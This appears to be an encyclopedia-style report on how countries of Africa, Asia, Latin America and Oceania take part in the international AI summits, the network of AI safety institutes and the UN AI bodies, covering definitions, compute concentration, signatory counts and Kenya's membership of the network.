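# Global-majority countries in international AI safety forums and institutes

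## The countries, the forums and the institutes

International AI safety forums are the summits, networks and organisations through which governments deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first was a summit the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Since then governments have held three more summits, linked their national testing bodies in a network, set up a scientific panel and a dialogue at the United Nations, and founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. Most countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania had little part in the first of these efforts, although most of the world's people live there. Researchers and officials disagree about how much these countries take part today and whether they benefit, partly because they differ on which countries to count.

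### Which countries make up the global majority

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the global majority as countries in Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, Asia and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation and whose communities have been sorted along racial lines into ethnic minorities. Because the definition covers past marginalisation, a country can belong even if it is no longer poor. The criterion about ethnic minorities is harder to apply to a state, since most people are not a minority in their own country. It reflects the term's earlier use for people of African, Asian, Indigenous or Latin American descent, who make up about 85 per cent of humanity. For Oceania, the paper lists fourteen countries, from the Cook Islands to Vanuatu, and leaves out Australia and New Zealand.

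"Global South" is the older term and covers much the same countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, traces its rise to the 1970s, when it began to replace "Third World", and above all to the Brandt report of 1980, in which an international commission separated the richer countries, mostly northern, from the poorer ones by income per head. The term has since become a diplomatic banner as well, and the political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) argued that this is now its main value. There is no agreed list of members, and the nearest official substitute is the United Nations grouping of "developing economies". In UNCTAD's *Country classification*, this grouping covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Even in this grouping, each state decides for itself whether it counts as developing.

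The World Bank sorts economies by gross national income per head, not by geography or history. For the year to June 2027 a country counts as low-income at $1,175 or less and as high-income above $14,375, with two middle-income groups in between, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Low- and middle-income countries are therefore not the same set as the global majority. Albania, Serbia and Ukraine are middle-income but European, while Barbados, Uruguay and the Seychelles belong to the global majority but are high-income. A country can also change group when its statistics are revised. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six countries that moved up in July 2026, including Jordan, whose statisticians found the economy nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought, and Togo, where a census cut the population estimate by 11.7 per cent.

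Three countries show how much the choice of definition matters. The UN classifies China as a developing economy, and the World Bank classifies it as an upper-middle-income one. Okolo and Raji appear to include it in the global majority, though they call it a "notable exception" to the concentration of AI resources in the West. The white paper *Voice and Access in AI* uses a rival term, "Global AI Majority", which it contrasts with "frontier AI states". This term divides countries by whether they build the strongest systems, so it would presumably put China on the same side as the United States. China is the world's second-largest producer of AI models, and without it the global majority has very little model development.

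The UN classifies Singapore as a developing economy, while the World Bank classifies it as high-income. In *A new writing series*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) wrote that in January 2025 India became the first global-majority country to launch an AI safety institute. Singapore already belonged to the international network of such institutes by then, so Okolo must not have counted it as a global-majority country. Including Singapore raises the number of global-majority members in that ten-member network from one (Kenya) to two.

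Chile is a high-income country and a member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich, yet Okolo and Raji place it in the global majority. Chile hosted Latin America's first ministerial summit on the ethics of AI in 2023, and Uruguay, also a high-income country, hosted the second in 2024. A definition limited to low- and middle-income countries would exclude both hosts.

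Income groups are more useful than the "global majority" category for studying which governments can afford a testing laboratory. The category is better for studying who helped to write the rules, provided that the report gives any total that depends on China or Singapore both with and without that country.

### Frontier AI, evaluations and safety institutes

Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, explains that general-purpose AI can handle a wide range of tasks without being designed specifically for each. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one, so no permanent list or threshold defines the term. Many useful AI systems are far from the frontier, including the older machine-learning systems that help to diagnose disease or model the climate. The distinction matters because the first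 summit focused on frontier AI, while many governments mostly encounter AI as finished products built by others.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers choose a question, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether it refuses to help a user commit a crime. They write a set of tasks that address the question, run the model on each one, usually many times, and score the results. They may check answers against a key, as in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, or need a human expert or a second AI model to judge them. The result is normally the percentage of attempts in which the model succeeded. It applies to the tasks, language and conditions tested, and a government can infer less from it about how the model would perform in others.

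Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model if one gives it more time, better tools or a more carefully worded prompt. Governments therefore want to agree on testing methods. In December 2025 several of them met in San Diego to compare how they conduct automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. NIST (2026), the United States standards agency, reports that a preliminary consensus emerged.

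An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Sengupta says these institutes usually combine state backing with technical expertise, and that they evaluate systems, conduct safety research, and share what they learn with other governments, companies and universities. Much of the testing happens before a model's release. The developer gives the institute early access and receives the findings while it can still change the model or add safeguards. These arrangements are mostly voluntary. A company can decline or limit what the testers see, and an institute generally has no power to stop a release. The European Commission, which belongs to the network alongside the national institutes, is unusual because it also enforces a law on AI.

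The United Kingdom opened the first publicly funded institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and works on voluntary benchmarks and the science of measurement. Singapore's institute instead emphasizes testing in several languages, and India set up its own to support research on Indian data and social conditions. The institutes' names are a poor guide to what they do, and "AI safety institute" remains the convenient label for all of them.

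### The five bodies

By October 2023, before any of the bodies in the table below existed, the group Global Partners Digital had counted more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance, according to Sengupta. Many of those concern ethics, trade or human rights in general. The five in the table deal directly with advanced AI and its risks, or have become the main alternatives to the forums that do.

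| Body | Year | Convenor | Membership | Power to bind states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 2023 | A different host each time: United Kingdom, South Korea, France, India; Geneva follows in 2027 | Governments that the host invites | None; declarations are voluntary |
| Institute network | 2024 | Its members, with the United Kingdom as coordinator | Nine countries and the European Union | None |
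| UN Panel | Created 2025, appointed 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 individual experts | None; it issues reports |
| UN Dialogue | Created 2025, first held 2026 | United Nations | All UN member states | None |
| WAICO | 2026 | China | States that join | Only what its founding agreement lays down for members |

The institute network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Sengupta dates its launch to the Seoul summit of May 2024, but the UK AI Security Institute dates it to November 2024. In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents as a sharper focus on measurement. The UN Panel is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN Dialogue is the Global Dialogue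 on AI Governance, and WAICO is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

### Where AI is built

The governments in these forums start from very unequal positions. Developers in the United States released 50 notable AI models in 2025 and developers in China released 30, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. South Korea followed with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. A model can qualify as "notable" through heavy citation or historical importance. This is a looser standard than "frontier", so frontier development is probably at least as concentrated. Companies built 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and three of them (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) built 42. The global majority's share of notable models is about a third if China is included, but no other global-majority country is among the leading producers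 that the survey charts.

A wider count, which includes smaller and less prominent models, shows a similar pattern. Stanford HAI reports that by the end of 2025 it included 1,618 models from the United States, 849 from China and 666 from Europe and Central Asia. The Middle East and North Africa, a region that includes Israel, had 74, South Asia had 21, and Latin America and the Caribbean had two. These figures are low partly because the records are incomplete. The count leaves out sub-Saharan Africa's models, although researchers have built several for African languages, including AfriBERTa and EthioLLM. It therefore overstates the gap in the number of models. Complete records would be unlikely to change the gap much for the most expensive models, which require tens of thousands of specialised chips.

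Computing capacity is more concentrated still. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the large groups of chips that train and run AI models. China held 15 per cent, which left about a tenth for all other countries combined, rich and poor. The American share is somewhat lower when measured by electrical power. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, 67 per cent of it in the United States. China is also far behind on individual sites. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's database *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus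 2 in Tennessee.

Most of this capacity is private. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government without such companies can rent from them or build its own machines, but few global-majority governments have built many. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, compared with eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in the Middle East and North Africa and two in South Asia, and its chart does not list sub-Saharan Africa.

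AI researchers are more evenly spread across countries than computing hardware. According to Stanford HAI, the United States had about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in 2025, India 50,500, Germany 48,500 and Brazil 11,100. The data exclude China, which publishes more AI research than any other country and produced 41 of the hundred most-cited papers of 2024. Totals also favour large countries. Per 100,000 inhabitants, Singapore has 110 leading authors and inventors and the United States 65, while India is not among the top fifteen countries. No African country is in the ranking, and Okolo put African researchers' share of publications at AI conferences below 0.05 per cent.

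India has nearly a quarter as many leading researchers as the United States, and Stanford HAI finds that it is shifting from losing such people to gaining them. Yet all of South Asia accounts for only 21 recorded models and two public supercomputers. India seems to lack computing power and capital more than trained people. Much of Africa is short of all three, and only 37 per cent of Africans used the internet in 2024, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide, according to figures that Okolo and Raji cite.

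## Attending, signing and setting the agenda at the AI summits

Twenty-eight states signed the declaration at the first AI summit, and 89 signed at the fourth. The rise is weak evidence that more countries have influence, because the list of signatories doesn't show whether a government argued over every clause or received a finished text a week before the meeting.

### Five degrees of taking part

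Being invited is the lowest degree, and a government has reached it if its representatives were in the room.

A government signs by putting its name to the summit's final text, which is a separate step from attending. The United States and the United Kingdom attended the 2025 Paris summit but did not sign, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. A government can also sign without having attended. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, although it is not on the list of countries at the summit in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

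A government has helped to draft a text if it can point to words added or removed at its request. Outsiders can seldom check this because hosts rarely publish drafts, and a passage that suits a country does not prove that the country wrote it.

Agenda-setting happens earlier, when someone decides what the text will be about. The host chooses the themes, sets up the working groups and draws up the guest list. One sign of this influence is that the subjects change when the host changes.

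The last degree is when a government can act on the outcome after the summit, for example by testing a model before a ministry buys it or checking whether a company kept a promise. This takes staff, computing power and access to models. A country may have all three without ever hosting a summit, and a host may lack them.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Thirteen of the 28 states at Bletchley belonged to the global majority, based on the UN's grouping of developing economies. Brazil and Chile came from Latin America, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda from Africa. The other eight were China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Without China and Singapore, the number is 11. No Caribbean or Pacific island state took part, and India was the only country from South Asia.

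Every country represented at Bletchley is listed under the declaration, so attending amounted to signing. Britain set the agenda, which concentrated on frontier AI. Signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of such risks and to develop national policies to address them. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but didn't promise any. Global-majority diplomats may have asked for that passage, or a British official may equally have written it to make the text more attractive to them.

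A smaller group met at the summit to discuss the testing of new models. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement from that session, lists ten states, the European Union and ten companies as participants, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Of the 13 global-majority governments that signed the summit's declaration on frontier risk, only Singapore took part. Singh and colleagues describe the outcome as an agreement that states would lead the testing of next-generation models before deployment, partly through safety institutes.

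Six months later, the same ten states and the European Union signed the leaders' text in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces that text and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which the leaders proposed an international network for AI safety science. Singapore was again the only global-majority signatory. Singh and colleagues note the absence of India, China, South Africa and Brazil.

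A day later, ministers from 27 states and the European Union agreed on a second, longer statement. Twelve of the 27 states belonged to the global majority: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Mexico was new, and Brazil and China had dropped out.

The ministers' statement contains more for the global majority than the Bletchley text does. Ministers recognised that testing methods must take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and they encouraged developing countries to join the work. Much of the rest applied to only a few signatories. Ministers accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but few if any of the 12 had a frontier developer. They also planned to share test data through their safety institutes "or other relevant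 institutions", which most of the 12 had yet to set up.

### Paris

Twenty-seven states signed a plan in Seoul to agree on the level at which a model's risks become severe, and their ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. France, the next host, had other priorities, and the change of host was enough to shift the focus of the summit's main text. According to Singh and colleagues, the statement issued in Paris in February 2025 dealt mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusivity. The phrase "AI safety" appears in it six times, compared with 15 times in the Bletchley text and 14 in the Seoul one.

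Fifty-eight states signed in Paris, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, which is the African Union's secretariat. (Singh and colleagues also give the number as 57 elsewhere in the same collection.) The Commission's signature gave Africa a collective presence it had lacked at Bletchley and Seoul, but it does not replace the signatures of member states.

The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign for opposite reasons. The United Kingdom objected that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. In his speech, the American vice-president called for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that heavy European regulation could impede innovation. The summit had gained 30 signatories since Bletchley, but it had lost the United States, where companies build most of the leading models.

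### New Delhi: who signed

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a global-majority country. Published counts of the signatories to its declaration differ, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit ended. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) gave the first total, 86 countries and two international organisations, the source of the widely repeated figure of 88. On 24 February India's technology ministry announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, still gave the total as 91 in the second half of March.

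The signatory list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) supports that total. It includes 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh is on the list, but Costa Rica and Guatemala are not. Adding those two makes 89 states and two organisations. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries, which matches neither the list nor the ministry's announcement.

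| Text | States that signed | Global-majority states | Without China and Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | 12 | 11 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 | 46 | 44 |

The number of global-majority signatories more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but their share rose only from 46 to 52 per cent because most of Europe also joined. Africa went from three signatories to 12, and Latin America and the Caribbean from two to 12. Of the 46 global-majority signatories at New Delhi, 34 had not signed the Bletchley text or either of the Seoul texts, including very small states such as Bhutan, Fiji and the Seychelles.

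The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia signed in New Delhi. Nigeria and Türkiye, which signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, are not on the list of signatories, nor are South Africa, Argentina, Pakistan and Vietnam. Their absence does not prove that they refused to sign. But Singh and colleagues report delegations from more than 100 countries, so a dozen or so governments seem to have attended without signing.

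### New Delhi: the agenda and the text

India organised the summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. The groups covered skills, inclusion, trusted AI, energy and resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Only the group on trusted AI continued Bletchley's main focus on safety. The others dealt with how countries that buy or adapt AI systems can get chips, data, trained people and useful applications.

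The declaration follows the same plan, with a short passage for each working group. In most passages, the signatories acknowledge the importance of a subject and then "take note" of something the group produced. These products include the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a set of principles on access to computing power, data and models, and the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects that have worked and could be copied elsewhere. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short declaration. Taking note of the Charter is much weaker than adopting it, and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter.

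The word "safety" does not appear in the summit declaration. According to Singh and colleagues, India's working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tests and tools that global-majority countries could use. In the declaration, the heading is "Secure and Trusted AI", and the signatories recognise a "Trusted AI Commons". The word was evidently removed, and a likely reason is that this made the text easier for the United States to sign. At the summit, the United States said it strongly disagreed with any mechanism for governing AI globally, but it still endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation.

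Most of this bargaining took place before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that the Council's secretariat sent to member governments on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final declaration. It already contains the "Trusted AI Commons", and the final text differs from it only in spelling, grammar and the list of names. The draft is labelled "revised", so some governments had probably asked for changes by then, but it does not identify them. By the time delegations arrived, a government that disliked the wording could do little except decline to sign. The public saw the text much later. TIME reported during the summit that few details were available and that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised the final draft and the signatories for the Saturday.

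India hosted the summit and set its agenda, and as host it presumably led the drafting. For the other 45 global-majority signatories, the record shows only that they signed.

### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian firm Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the summit. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) describes the two pledges in the commitments.

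Under the first, the companies will publish statistics on how people use their systems, drawn from anonymised and aggregated records, so that governments can see the effect on jobs and skills. They may do this themselves or contribute to an international effort, in either case by the next summit. The statistics could be useful to a labour ministry in a country with little data of its own. However, the companies decide what to measure, and a global total without separate figures for Kenya or Peru would be of little help to either country.

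In the second pledge, the companies commit to evaluating how well their systems perform in a range of languages and cultural settings, and to working with local organisations on tests for underrepresented languages. Each company can choose the languages, the benchmarks and the models it tests, so it could meet the pledge by testing one model in a few widely spoken languages.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who come from civil society groups and a university centre that work on this problem, call the testing pledge the first of its kind and "a massive step forward". They credit years of work by language researchers and campaigners. They also fear that the pledge will become a box-checking exercise, because many existing tests are translations from English that miss what local users would ask. They want independent testers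 who do not need a company's permission, and regular publication of the detailed results.

There is little sign so far that companies are delivering on the pledges. The usage data is not due until the Geneva summit in 2027, but no joint progress report appears to have come out by early December 2026. In its analysis *The Big Picture*, the consultancy The Asia Group expects companies to report through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. If they do, India and the other countries the pledges are meant to help would be reading the results in a system the G7 designed.

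### Whether hosting changed the agenda

Indian officials and several analysts regard New Delhi as a turning point. According to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, Vaishnaw told reporters that the world had accepted Prime Minister Narendra Modi's human-centric vision of AI. Singh and colleagues argue that India proved a country outside the small group of frontier developers can set the terms of a major technology negotiation, and that later hosts will find the new direction hard to reverse. Brookings also sees the organising idea shifting from safety to the spread and use of AI. Carnegie India advised the working group on economic growth and social good and contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons, so it was not a neutral observer, but its description of the agenda matches the published text.

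Critics say companies dominated the New Delhi summit. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) acknowledge in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that it was the first summit to admit people without an invitation. It recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. But they report that the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised these objections on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day. Researchers and campaigners increasingly met at side events instead, such as the Global South AI Research Colloquium.

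The event did resemble a trade fair in many ways. More than 300 exhibitors filled ten pavilions, and India announced over $200 billion of investment. Two Indian conglomerates could account for a sum of that size, since Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. The money is for data centres in India, which do not directly benefit the other global-majority signatories. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) includes the complaint that the declaration is too generic to protect the public.

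Both sides can be right, because they are mostly describing different things. India chose the subjects, and companies and ministers spent a week on them. The complaint about civil society is about who could speak within that agenda. Who could speak also affects what countries can do afterwards, because in countries without a government testing laboratory, university researchers and rights groups are probably the first to notice when a system fails local users.

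India's own effect on the agenda is harder to determine. Alanoca and Okolo regard the New Delhi summit as a continuation of Paris, where governments had already turned from safety and governance towards innovation and national champions. Most of the fall in references to safety came before India took over, which supports their view. India's clearest contribution is the pledge on multilingual testing. Ministers in Seoul had recognised the need for such tests in 2024, but companies did not pledge to run them until the New Delhi summit.

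The New Delhi declaration gained its broad support with a weaker text. It contains less on safety than the Paris text and places no obligations on its signatories, but two important countries that did not sign in Paris signed it.

India's ability to act on the results is growing from a low base. The government aims to have 100,000 GPUs in its public computing programme by the end of 2026. In October, however, industry figures were still urging it to strengthen its safety institute so that the institute could test new models, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). They were reacting to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact that President Trump and the heads of the leading American AI companies had signed on 29 September. The companies made these promises, their most prominent on safety,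 to a single government seven months after the New Delhi summit.

Other governments have called for AI safety measures outside the summits. The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides*, an opinion column, describes a call by Finland and Norway for mandatory testing before release, common standards for reporting incidents and a body to verify compliance. Twenty-eight countries, not including the United States or China, have endorsed the call.

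For poorer signatories, the Global AI Impact Commons is the most usable product of the New Delhi summit. Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now piloting. The tool needs few resources, and the countries share a common-law tradition. A justice ministry can follow that example without a laboratory or a frontier model. The Commons still needs permanent staff and funding to check and update its entries, and Singh and colleagues warn that it could otherwise become an unreliable archive. They also suggest adding failed projects.

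### Countries that sign many texts, and countries that sign none

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI checked which of the 193 UN member states had joined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. These included the OECD and G20 principles, a statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries were party to all seven, while 118, most of them in the global majority, were party to none.

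The first of those numbers is less informative than it looks. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have had a full score. The figure of 118 is better evidence of exclusion, but it is out of date. Bhutan, the Gambia and Guyana were probably among the 118 in 2024 and have since signed in New Delhi.

The Global Index for AI Safety 2025 used a smaller sample and found that six of 40 countries had signed all five international texts it considered. The sample leaves out about four-fifths of UN members, so it cannot show how many countries had signed none of them.

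Both counts give equal weight to every text and every signature. Neither distinguishes a country that the host left out from one that had no official to send or was not interested in the subject. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) names differences in development, capacity to govern and priorities as obstacles to cooperation, and any of these could keep a country off a list.

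According to the summits' own lists, nine global-majority countries signed at all three of Bletchley, the ministers' meeting in Seoul and New Delhi: Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, only Singapore took part in the Bletchley session on testing and signed the leaders' text in Seoul. India is the only one of the nine to have hosted a summit so far, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

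## Who belongs to the network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes has had the same ten members since its launch. Nine global-majority countries signed at Bletchley, at the ministers' meeting in Seoul and in New Delhi, but only two of them, Kenya and Singapore, belong to the network.

### How the ten members came together

The network began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, the leaders said they wanted a network "among key partners", but didn't explain what would make a country a key partner. They also made a non-binding list of things that institutes might do together, such as exchanging information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, building tests and datasets jointly, and sharing technical resources.

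Germany and Italy signed that text, but Kenya did not. In September 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that the network would hold its first meeting in San Francisco. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), each member would send experts from its AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". Raimondo spoke of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners". *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the think tank CSIS, reports that the September announcement confirmed Kenya as the last member, in place of Germany and Italy.

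The two European countries still take part, but through the European Union's seat, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). France is also in the EU but kept its own seat, perhaps because that May two French research bodies had announced a joint programme for testing general-purpose AI.

Nobody has published the reasons for choosing Kenya. The network had no written procedure for deciding eligibility, and Adan and colleagues describe it as more a gathering of separate bodies than an organization in its own right. The United States convened the meeting, so it probably had the most influence over the choice.

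Kenya was easy to invite because it already had an official dedicated to technology diplomacy when the United States was looking for an African partner. President William Ruto had appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024. *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* (Opoku, 2026) says no other African country had created such a post before. Thigo already sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Kenya co-sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI the same month he was appointed.

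Technical capacity cannot explain the list of members, and political closeness seems to have counted for at least as much. Kenya joined without having a testing institute. China is a leading AI developer but is not a member, and Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist admitting its government. They note that the United Arab Emirates, which also develops AI close to the frontier, is not a member either.

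The members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as the first chair. They agreed to work together on safety research, good testing practice, common ways to interpret test results, and "global inclusion and information sharing". NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* also lists more than $11 million in pledges for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and audio). South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years and Australia about $1.4 million a year. American foundations and an industry-backed fund promised most of the rest.

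The only pledge meant for poorer countries was $3.8 million from the American aid agency USAID for work on safe and responsible AI in its partner countries. The Trump administration closed the agency in 2025, so probably little of this money arrived. The technical work was also concentrated in a few institutes. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint test, which was of a Meta model.

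### A new name and a British coordinator

The first chair, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after President Trump took office, and the post stayed empty for months. In July 2025 the members elected Oliver Ilott, director of the UK's institute, to succeed her. THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that the members also argued about the network's name. The United States wanted to replace "Safety" with "Standards" and the United Kingdom wanted "Security", each to match its own institute's new name. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep "Safety".

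In December 2025 the members agreed on a name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science and contains none of the three words. It looks like a compromise in which the three Asian members lost the word they had defended and the two largest institutes did not get the words they had proposed. Kenya's position in the argument is not on record. The United Kingdom took over as "Network Coordinator", and the network seems to have dropped the title of chair along with its old name.

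The United States still takes part in the network. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute says it wants the network's practices to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promises to advocate for US interests there. It adds that the members' early consensus on automated testing reflects many of its own efforts. All governments pursue their interests in such bodies, but few can also write the first draft of the technical guidance.

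AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the original ten members at the network's meeting in Seoul in July 2026, where they presented their first joint guidance for outside testers. No new member appears to have joined by early December.

### How wide the gap is

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. If every EU state is counted, the network covers 35 of the UN's 193 members, or 18 per cent. Kenya is the only member among Africa's 54 states. None of the 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean belongs, nor does any state in the Middle East or the Pacific islands.

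The network's ten members, again counting the whole EU, have about 1.2 billion inhabitants, or roughly one in seven people worldwide. India alone has more people than that. Kenya and Singapore together have some 63 million, less than 1 per cent of the global majority's population. Kenya accounts for about 57 million of these, so leaving out Singapore changes the share little.

Budgets and staffing are harder to compare because members report them differently. CSIS assembled the fullest comparison in late 2024 from public documents and conversations with officials. A typical institute then had about $10 million a year, and the more established ones employed 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts. The United Kingdom had far more money, about £50 million ($65 million) a year. Canada had promised C$50 million without saying over how many years, and the European Commission expected its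 AI safety unit to have around 50 staff. These figures are two years old, and several institutes have since changed their names and priorities, but the figures are still useful for showing what a laboratory of this kind costs to run.

### What Kenya's seat is worth

Kenya is probably the only member of the network without its own testing body, and it appears to have published no budget or staff figure for testing AI models. CSIS noted in 2024 that neither Kenya nor Australia had said whether it would set up an institute. Australia announced one in November 2025, and France now has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

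In practice, the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, which Opoku describes as Kenya's diplomatic mission for emerging technologies, holds the country's seat. Thigo himself represented Kenya in San Francisco, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Other members could send professional testers.

Kenya does have a five-year national strategy for AI as a whole. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts its cost at 152 billion shillings, or roughly $1.2 billion. That figure is what the strategy would require, not what the treasury has set aside, and it covers research, innovation and deployment in general. Germany, the EU, Canada and the United Kingdom helped develop the strategy. The International Science Council (2026) finds that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants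 and multinational companies.

Kenya's government has also begun to build institutions. In June 2026 the cabinet created a standing committee to steer AI policy (CIPIT, *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A bill published the same month would set up an independent AI commissioner and place new duties on high-risk systems (EY, *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). Neither body is a testing laboratory, but the commissioner would soon need staff who can check suppliers' claims about their systems.

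Kenya's economy is less than a twentieth the size of the United Kingdom's. If Kenya spent the same share of national income on an AI safety institute as the United Kingdom does, the institute would receive a little over $2 million a year. The typical institute described by CSIS had more than four times as much.

Adan and colleagues separate the information that institutes can easily share from the information they will probably guard. The first kind includes how a country set up its institute, which models it tests and for what, its testing software, and its definition of an AI incident. A state without a laboratory needs this kind most, but it can get some of it without joining the network. The British and Singaporean testing tools, Inspect and Project Moonshot, are free for anyone to download, and the network's guidance is public. Officials in Ghana, which is outside the network, can read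 the same documents as officials in Kenya, which is a member, though somewhat later.

Members could gain more from seeing each other's test results, because an institute without access to a model would still learn what the model can do. Adan and colleagues give two reasons why members may not share them. Companies may refuse to cooperate with an institute if they expect it to pass the findings to nine others, and governments are reluctant to share results that concern national security, such as a model's ability to assist a cyberattack. Membership also doesn't bring access to the models. Developers arrange access with individual institutes, and an institute must exist before a developer can sign an agreement with it.

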